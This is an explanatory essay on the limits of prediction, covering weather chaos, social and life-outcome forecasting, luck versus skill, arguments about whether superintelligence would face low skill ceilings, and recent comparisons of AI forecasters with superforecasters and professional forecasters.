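Forecasters cannot control a storm, so they depend on prediction alone. People usually credit the two-week limit on weather forecasts to Edward Lorenz, but Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to Jule Charney and others, who reported in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

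In 1969 Lorenz described how forecasts could have an absolute limit, whereas the formula above lets a forecaster extend the horizon indefinitely by measuring better. He argued that errors in small features such as gusts grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, and then spread upwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error takes 8 days to spread from mid-sized weather systems to the largest, 4 days to reach the mid-sized ones from the next size down, 2 days for the step before that, and so on. The total never exceeds 16 days, however small the feature in which the error began. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) also describes errors in turbulent flow passing from small scales to large ones in a finite time.

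Lorenz's model left out some of the processes that drive real weather, as he later acknowledged. Modern models that include them give a slightly longer limit. For the middle latitudes, Vonich and Hakim cite estimates of about 15 days if forecasters cut today's starting errors tenfold and 17 days with nearly perfect starting data. They also cite estimates of more than 20 days for the tropics with nearly perfect starting data, and about 23 days for averages over many forecasts.

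Actual forecasts fall well short of this. Heninger and Johnson estimate that simulations become worse than a guess from the local climate record after about 10 days. They note that short-range forecasts have improved linearly over time, and guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem.

Machine learning has changed the amount of computing that forecasting takes more than how far ahead forecasts can look. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed weather now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, with far less computing. Researchers had long doubted that this could work, and one estimate put the records needed at $10^{30}$ years. That estimate assumed that forecasts are made by finding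 the most similar day in the past and copying what happened next, and people mistook the limit on that method for a limit on forecasting itself.

The networks' errors still grow exponentially. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours for several of them, with errors starting to level off after day 8, as the forecasts become little better than climate averages. At 35 hours per doubling, a tenfold cut in the starting error extends the useful forecast by $35\times\log_2 10\approx 116$ hours, just under five days.

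How far ahead anyone can predict also depends on what they are predicting. The Madden–Julian Oscillation is a slow pulse of cloud and rain that travels around the tropics. *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) estimates that it stays predictable for about 20 days in a simple linear model and about 40 in a detailed set of seasonal forecasts, assuming each model is perfect.

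### Thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit by working backwards. They ran GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps, from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the recorded weather, worked out which small changes to the starting data would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process. The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in such data.

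After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less squared error on average than the originals, and the smallest improvement was 77%. For 61 of the starting times, the researchers tuned the data against 32 days of weather. They scored these forecasts by how well the predicted departures from normal matched the real ones. A perfect match scores 1, and the usual threshold for usefulness is 0.6. The forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained measurably better than the originals for 33 days.

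Vonich and Hakim conclude that, with the right starting data, a forecast can succeed far beyond two weeks, and suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. They do not claim that anyone could find such data in time for a real forecast.

The procedure may also have encoded the later weather in the starting data. It could adjust millions of numbers, and in a chaotic model tiny adjustments have large effects weeks later, so the adjustments could have steered the model towards the known outcome. Vonich and Hakim reply that the adjustable numbers are only 1.6% as many as those the forecast had to match. But neighbouring places and hours have similar weather, so the numbers to match are far from independent.

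When they gave the adjusted data to a different network, Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the adjustment therefore corrected real mistakes in the starting data, but much of it probably compensated for faults in GraphCast itself.

Another reason for caution is that weather networks lack the real butterfly effect, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues found. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while in the networks small errors grow no faster than large ones. The networks can also run backwards. One that the team trained to "predict" earlier weather made useful predictions for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. A physics simulation run in reverse blows up almost at once.

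To find the cause, they trained 12 networks of identical design on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at wide time intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Networks given everything behaved like the true system, including its butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0 when it moved forward one hour at a time instead of 24, although a network that runs 24 times as often also has more chances to add its own errors.

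So networks forecast well partly because their training data leave out the fast details through which errors spread. They learn the average effect of those details without tracking them. This explains how they could improve on older forecasts, but it also makes slow error growth in a network poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere. The two-week limit looks less certain than it did a decade ago, but nobody has yet beaten it by much with a forecast issued in advance.

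### How far a tweet will spread

Human affairs have no known equations, so nobody can calculate a horizon for them. Researchers instead measure how much of the variation in some outcome a forecaster can explain. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, split success $S$ into skill $Q$, meaning any stable quality of the person or product, and luck, meaning everything else. Luck's share is the variance left among cases of equal skill:

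$$F=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid Q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}=1-R^2$$

$R^2$ is the share of variance that a perfect forecaster could explain, from 0 for pure luck to 1 for pure skill. If incomes in a trade have a variance of 100, and incomes among people of equal skill have a variance of 40, then $F$ is 0.4 and a forecaster who knows only skill can reach an $R^2$ of at most 0.6.

Martin and colleagues tried to predict how often other users would share a tweet, using only information available before someone posted it. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language sites, trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge. They ran 1,000 copies of each case, with the same first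 user and the same post, so any difference between copies had to come from chance.

| Forecaster's information | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Real tweets, content only | under 0.05 |
| Real tweets, basic facts about the user | nearly 0.2 |
| Real tweets, with the user's past success added | 0.42 |
| The same, for tweets with complete information | 0.48 |
| Simulation, equally catchy posts, perfect knowledge | 0.93 |
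| Simulation, catchiness varying by 15%, perfect knowledge | 0.60 |
| Simulation, equally catchy posts, estimates of catchiness off by 30% | under 0.60 |

On the real tweets, a user's past success alone predicted almost as well as everything combined, which suggests that further facts of the same kind would add little. The simulated ceilings apply only to the simulated world. They fell from 0.93 to 0.60 when the researchers let posts differ slightly, so other assumptions could change them again.

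Forecasters do better when they can see how a post or film performs in its first days. As with catching the ball, a studio that could not predict a flop can still change its advertising after the opening weekend.

### Families and their futures

A larger test used data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave research teams 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, from birth to age nine. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. Because all 160 teams used the same data, nobody could blame a poor overall result on one team's method. The organisers withheld the answers, so no team could inflate its score by testing a model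 on cases it had already seen.

The best $R^2$ was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. For the child's persistence, eviction, a parent's layoff and a parent's job training, it was between 0.03 and 0.06. An $R^2$ of 0.19 means the typical error is only 10% smaller than from guessing the average for everyone. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one about how the child or family was doing when the child was nine, came close to the winners and beat many other entries.

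The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and all the teams tended to miss on the same families. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives a reason not to rank the outcomes by these $R^2$ scores, which are hard to compare between common and rare events. Layoffs affected 21% of the training families, and eviction affected 6%.

Agreement among 160 teams can mean that they have reached the limit of what is predictable or that they are all missing the same thing. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

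### Missing data or chance

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back and interviewed 40 of the families. They also divided a forecaster's average squared error into two parts. With $X$ for the recorded facts, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat f$ for the prediction,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

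Learning error comes from not knowing the true average outcome for people with the same recorded facts. A better forecaster could reduce it, but doing so is hard. Even a model with only 1,000 of the facts and their pairwise combinations has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had about 2,000 families to learn from. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical. No forecaster can remove it using the same records, but someone with better records might.

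The interviews turned up examples of what the survey data missed. Lola's grades were better than predicted, and a neighbour who got her ready for school each morning may have helped, but the survey data did not measure the network of people who supported her. Hennessey told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought and her mother sometimes threw her out. Better questions might have recorded both. Bella's father died after the last survey the teams could use, and her schoolwork collapsed. No question at age nine could have recorded his death, though a doctor might have known something about his health.

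Adding families to a study reduces only learning error. Asking each family more questions reduces irreducible error, but it can make predictions worse overall because there is more to learn from the same number of families. New kinds of data may help more than new questions. For example, *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that a language model reading essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their education and cognitive ability about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. It is unclear whether this would work for today's pupils.

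So the Fragile Families result sets a ceiling for forecasters who have those survey answers, but it is weak evidence about how much of a life is chance. The tweet simulations isolate chance, but in an invented world. An agent that could collect its own information would have a higher ceiling than either set of forecasters, and nobody has measured how much higher.

The forecast might not be necessary anyway. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but got 1.75 in a term when he took online classes in the basement and played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

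### Luck that caps and luck that hides

Luck limits how often even the best player can win at coin-chess, an invented game in which a three-sided coin settles two games out of three. A player who won every game of chess would still win only two thirds of her games of coin-chess.

Poker looks just as lucky over an evening, but skill outweighs luck over enough hands. Suppose a player wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds. After $n$ blocks of 100 hands, her expected winnings are $5n$ big blinds and the standard deviation is $100\sqrt n$, so her expected winnings are $\sqrt n/20$ standard deviations above zero. Reaching two standard deviations takes $n=1{,}600$, or 160,000 hands, which is 800 hours at 200 hands an hour.

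| Hands played | Expected winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance of being behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 16% |
| 160,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | less than one in a million |

Luck makes her skill hard to detect, but doesn't reduce its expected value. If she doubled her win rate, she would expect to win twice as much money from the first hand onwards, even though observers would need 40,000 hands to be equally sure that she was good.

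Returns to skill can therefore be high even when $R^2$ is low. If players' win rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, skill explains 0.25% of the variance in their results over 100 hands and 80% over 160,000 hands. The 100-hand results would look like pure luck in a study like the one on tweets. Insurers and lenders can likewise profit while predicting individual customers badly, because Lundberg and colleagues are right that group averages can be easy to estimate even when the people in each group differ greatly.

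With noise, an agent that learns by trial and error needs many more trials to find out whether a change has helped. Cepheus avoided this by calculating the value of each action instead of playing out hands and looking at the winnings. Some decisions, such as whether to start a war, also come up only once, so the luck has no chance to even out.

Bad luck can also bankrupt a winning player. If she has a fixed win rate and a bankroll of $B$ big blinds and never stops playing, she goes broke with a probability of about $e^{-2\mu B/\sigma^2}$, where $\mu$ is the average win per 100 hands and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. For the player above this is $e^{-B/1000}$, or 37% with 1,000 big blinds and 5% with 3,000. Doubling her win rate would lower the 37% to 14%. With a small bankroll, much of the benefit of skill is that it makes her less likely to go broke.

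## The argument that most real tasks have low skill ceilings

Luck and chaos lower the ceilings of particular tasks. Some writers argue that low ceilings are common enough to limit what even a very intelligent machine could achieve in the world. On this view, much of real life resembles tic-tac-toe:

1. On some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, a competent person already performs about as well as any agent could.
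2. Many of the most important real tasks are like this.
3. Therefore, an agent far more intelligent than people would do little better than they do at many of the most important tasks.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and tic-tac-toe proves the first premise. But the analogy isn't evidence that many important tasks are like tic-tac-toe, which someone would have to show task by task. Hard tasks can also lack headroom, as election forecasting would if nobody could improve the forecast.

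### Games, speed and irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without assigning it a probability.

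Narayanan and Kapoor think games give people the wrong idea about superintelligence. Machines far outperform people at chess because people are slow, but most real work does not require long, rapid calculations or fast reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to "blow past human performance" on relatively few real cognitive tasks.

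On many other tasks, they believe, the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. They make two specific predictions:

- **Forecasting.** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.
- **Persuasion.** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

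The condition about self-interest matters because subjects in persuasion tests often have little to lose. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that it is unclear how much to allow for known human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. A critic claims in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the predictions are already false or soon will be.

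A high irreducible error does not mean that people are close to it. Guessing 50% on every yes-or-no question gives an average squared error of 0.25. Suppose the best possible forecaster would get 0.15. People who scored 0.16 would be close to that limit, but people who scored 0.20 would have made only half of the possible improvement. Evidence that elections are partly random therefore does not show that people forecast them nearly as well as possible.

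### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the usual comparison between an AI system and an unaided person. They think the important question is who has power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among these tools, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

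This comparison can hide a great deal of headroom. Someone who copies a chess engine's moves plays exactly as well as the engine, but only because they contribute nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person working with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it, and that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. So their argument is mainly about whether people can stay in control, and it works only if the AI people use does what they want and is about as capable as any AI they compete with.

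In a later companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a medical AI that discovers a better drug may still have to wait for a regulator to approve it. They add that such limits *should* be external, so their claim is partly a recommendation. Rules like drug approval restrict an agent only while people enforce them, and they do not lower the task's skill ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that parts of their framework may eventually need revising, though not within the period they are trying to describe.

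### Long-term plans

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), make a narrower argument about strategy. They assume that a future AI system will far outperform today's people in many fields, and ask whether it could beat people who have AI tools. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI.

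Proponents of this argument expect an AI-run firm to have little advantage, because they think intelligence helps less the further ahead a task requires someone to look. An engineer's bridge design can be checked before anyone builds it, but nobody can confidently judge a ten-year plan to raise a company's value until the company has tried it. A plan's results become less predictable the further ahead it reaches, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

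Suppose forecast errors double every day until they reach 1, the error from always guessing the average. One forecaster starts with an error of 1/16, and a much more sophisticated one starts with an error of 1/1,024.

| Days ahead | Simple forecaster's error | Sophisticated forecaster's error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
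| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Sophistication helps most at intermediate distances. The psychologist Philip Tetlock similarly advises forecasters to focus on questions that are neither so easy that a rule of thumb is enough nor so hard that nobody can answer them. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer without AI tools, but that an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any, over a human one.

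### How clever leaders are

Barak and Edelman cite as evidence the cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. They report the average scores of men who later worked in various occupations, along with their earnings.

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
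| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that quick information processing isn't the key to leadership. If it were, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about 3 standard deviations above the mean, but even the heads of large companies score lower on average than doctors, who earn a third as much.

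The test could not have shown an average that high. Its scale runs from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a group of only top scorers would average just 2 standard deviations above the mean. Leaders fall well short of even that, but their scores rise with company size. This may mean that ability matters more when more is at stake, or that large companies attract cleverer candidates.

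The averages also show who gets the job, not how much better a company would do under a smarter chief executive. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they wouldn't keep overlooking better candidates. But that reply covers only the candidates companies can choose from, and the data don't measure what a company would gain from a chief executive that could read every document it produced.

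A leader can also make up for poor foresight by correcting a plan as it unfolds. An AI chief executive might gain a lot from noticing problems sooner, but a human one could use AI tools to do the same.

One reader of the essay commented that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy with a significant advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. This seems right for a contest that can be won in many ways, because one route with a high ceiling may be enough even if all the others have low ones. But when every part of a job has to go well, as in the economy with bottlenecks, one task with a low ceiling can hold back all the others.

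### Moves off the board

Tic-tac-toe has a low skill ceiling only as a set of pure rules, since players of a physical game can also bribe an opponent or move the pieces. Eliezer Yudkowsky says in *Logical game*, a short entry on AI safety, that we generally have to imagine a domain to find one that is indisputably narrow, because everything in the universe interacts, even a pebble and the Moon. On this view, almost all real domains are rich, meaning too large and irregular for people to search fully.

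A computer search meant to evolve an oscillating circuit once produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The researchers had thought of the task as one of connecting components, but the circuit could also use signals from other equipment in the room. Someone who calculated the skill ceiling from the components alone would have missed this solution.

However, having many options does not mean that a more intelligent agent would find better ones. The pebble pulls on the Moon, but no player can use that to win a game. Other options are useful but don't require great intelligence. Anyone can offer a bribe, so bribery may raise the ceiling without raising the returns to intelligence. The best undiscovered strategy may also be only slightly better than the best known one.

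The rich-domain claim is also more modest than it sounds. Its working form is that people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that they could not anticipate everything a superintelligence might do, unless it had no more options than a proof-checking machine. That is a sensible precaution for someone designing safeguards, but it does not establish that most tasks have large headroom.

### A world bigger than the agent

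The big world hypothesis is another reason to doubt that agents run out of things to learn. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024 that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They expect this to remain true as computing grows, because better sensors will reveal more detail and the world will contain more complex agents. The opposing view is that AI models converge on the same picture of reality as they grow. If so, an agent could eventually learn a good enough simulation of the world to act well without further learning.

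An agent that is part of the world cannot hold a complete model of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with Emmy, a character who lives inside the universe she is trying to understand. Because she is smaller than the universe, she cannot store even one fully correct, detailed hypothesis about it, let alone compare many, as standard theories of reasoning require.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, turn this idea into mathematics. Their agent is a pattern inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. They define the agent's *interactivity* as

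$$K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, either from nothing or with its past behaviour as input. An agent that repeats one action 1,000 times scores about zero, because a short program can produce that record without knowing the past. An agent that flips a fair coin 1,000 times also scores about zero, because the past does not help. If it instead repeats a sequence of 1,000 coin flips that it has already produced, it scores about 1,000 bits.

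Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity depends on its capacity. However large the agent becomes, it can use more capacity to increase its interactivity. They also prove that an agent seeking to maximise a practical version of the measure does worse if it stops learning. In tests on agents that could observe only their own actions, one type of network sustained its interactivity and increased it with added layers, while another type collapsed.

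These results are about interactivity, not about goals such as curing a disease or running a shop. In the tests, the agents had no outside world and only generated behaviour for themselves to learn. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could also learn other useful behaviour. A large world does not guarantee that every task in it has a high skill ceiling. A child is far smaller than the universe and can still play tic-tac-toe perfectly, because almost nothing in the universe affects which square she should mark.

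A big world may not reward extra ability much either. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision-maker with limited memory that must learn which of many possible states the world is in. If its memory grows faster than the number of states, the losses from bad decisions shrink to zero. If its memory grows no faster, it ends up ignoring almost all the states, and under a further assumption its performance eventually gets worse even as its memory keeps growing. So if the world grows more complex along with its agents, as Javed and Sutton expect, a larger agent could have enormous headroom and make no progress in using it.

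### Why experts stop improving

Research on human expertise helps to separate tasks with low ceilings from tasks that people are bad at learning. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which experts perform well in weather forecasting, chess, accounting and physics, and badly in clinical psychology, stockbroking, court judging and intelligence analysis. In some fields, experienced people are not much better than novices.

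Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had disagreed about how far to trust experts, agreed that skilled intuition requires a task with stable patterns and enough practice with quick, clear feedback. A task without stable patterns has a low ceiling for everyone. Experts can also stop improving far below the ceiling when there are patterns to learn but little feedback. An intelligence analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right, while a weather forecaster usually knows the next day.

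An AI system could overcome some of the limits of poor feedback, for example by studying the outcomes of thousands of old cases where one analyst sees only a few, but it could not find patterns where none exist. Kahneman and Klein say that long-term forecasts of individual stock prices and political events face this problem. They point out, however, that a task can be very uncertain and still reward skill, as poker and warfare do.

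Forecasting tournaments show that people can sometimes outperform experienced professionals. Tetlock's best volunteers, known as superforecasters, had no special expertise in the subjects of most questions. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other volunteers were about events 100 days away. They also reportedly beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30%, but that figure comes from an unnamed participant and the agencies have never confirmed it.

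Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but argues that this does not imply that people are close to them. An AI system could investigate many possible causes of an event at once, while a human forecaster who follows one of them risks losing track of the others. That would help on questions where the relevant facts exist but people lack the time to find them, though not on questions that depend on chance, such as a coin toss.

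## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the low-ceiling claim

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers have since compared AI systems with champion forecasters, debaters and professional fundraisers. The forecasting results need careful interpretation, because even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would score badly on events with probabilities near 50%.

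### The Brier score and its floor

The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores $0.3^2=0.09$ if it happens and $0.7^2=0.49$ if it doesn't. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the average score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero for a forecaster who says exactly $p$. The first term doesn't depend on her forecast, so it is the lowest average score she can get. For events that happen 70% of the time, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who always says 50% averages 0.25.

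| True chance of the event | Perfect forecaster | Always says 50% | Room for skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Detecting gaps this small takes many questions. On the 70% events, the perfect forecaster's lead over someone who always says 50% has a standard deviation of about 0.18 per question, so it takes about 84 questions for the average lead to reach two standard errors. Against a rival who always says 60%, it takes about 336.

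### How anyone could know the floor

We can observe whether a real event happened, but not its true chance. The floor on a forecaster's expected Brier score also depends on what she can find out. Suppose half of the 70% events really have a 90% chance and the other half 50%. Someone who can tell the two kinds apart has a floor of 0.17 instead of 0.21. A forecaster who says 70% every time is still perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the events happen, so good calibration does not show that she is near the floor.

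Researchers can measure the true chance of an outcome in a game by loading a saved position, playing on from it many times and counting the results. They can also change one thing and see what difference it makes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute is doing this with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. No one can replay an election, so for real questions the best evidence of a ceiling on accuracy is whether very different forecasters all stop improving at about the same score.

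When Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website, launched its FutureEval tests of AI forecasters in February, it said the tests would avoid saturation because forecasting questions can keep getting harder. Whether that works depends on why the questions are harder. A question that takes a week of research leaves a lot of room for skill, but one whose outcome is nearly a coin toss leaves almost none.

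### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, tests AI systems on two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. The benchmark compares the AI systems with superforecasters, the group that did best in Tetlock's tournaments.

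In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines the forecasts of several language models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the measured one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The figure was 14% to 16% for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These tests did not find a difference, but that does not establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

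AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table that covers only those questions. Cassi's system was also the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The Institute considers market questions the better test, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data, which language models do easily. It warned that its superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

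Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 superforecasters had mostly worked alone and barely updated their answers, although teams consistently beat individuals. It also objected that a climate database can answer some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but both points are fair, and the one about teams bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which specifically mentions teams.

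Forecasters may also be copying the current market price, which ForecastBench shows them. Good Judgment points out that an older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, checked the results of 527 forecasters in August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price they were shown, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so.

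The best machine and the best people may perform equally well because both forecast close to the market price. If that price is about as accurate as a forecast can be, this supports Narayanan and Kapoor's low-ceiling claim. But the price also reflects what human traders know and believe, so a forecaster who stays near it will overlook whatever those traders overlook.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecasting US interest rate decisions matched the market but did not beat it, and relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better on the September 2025 decision. They put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. One decision is weak evidence that they forecast better in general. Forecasting 100% instead of 90% improves the Brier score by 0.01 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.19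 if it doesn't, so it helps on average only if the true chance is above 95%.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

In Metaculus's own tournaments, professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, so the human baseline is current. In spring 2026, a team of ten Pros and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Metaculus organisers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots and compared the teams' combined predictions.

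On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave the true outcome. Zero means the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means that where the Pros gave the true outcome 50%, the bots typically gave it about 41%.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
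| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus reported a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for spring 2026. Even at the top of that range, the bots' lead would amount to giving 51% where the Pros gave 50%, so the spring result is evidence against a wide lead for either side. The bots did better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, but the samples were too small for firm conclusions.

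*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a summer gap between Pros and bots that could easily be chance, and the change since spring could be chance too. Individual Pros still did well, with nine of the ten beating every individual bot in spring and four doing so in summer.

By contrast, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate contest that anyone can enter. The Cup was decided on 5 September, and it was the first time a machine had won. People had taken the top two places in the spring. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, told *The Economist* that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to an article carried by the Hindustan Times.

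The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches with the Pros, because its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters and each season has only about fifty questions. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

### Trading profits and the value of speed

Some AI forecasters have made large profits. A developer at Preseen, a forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, an average gain of about 5% a day. The total return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch, another company, reported a more ordinary 6% gain on $100,000 since June.

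These profits do not require much better forecasts than the best people make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that a person might take hours to find a mispriced market and work out the right price, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can do this for hundreds of markets a week. The Preseen developer did not expect to repeat his gains, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and rivals were competing for the rest. The most famous return is the most extreme of many attempts, so luck probably played a part.

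Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, similarly argues that people often rely on judgement because they have no time for analysis, and that a language model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. More research can bring a forecaster closer to the floor, or lower the floor by turning up new facts, so an advantage in speed could become a large advantage in accuracy. So far, it has brought the bots about level with the Pros in their matches.

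A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from FutureSearch takes about ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

### Conditional and long-range questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its staff told Astral Codex Ten that the systems had probably improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters. The Institute is working on a new test.

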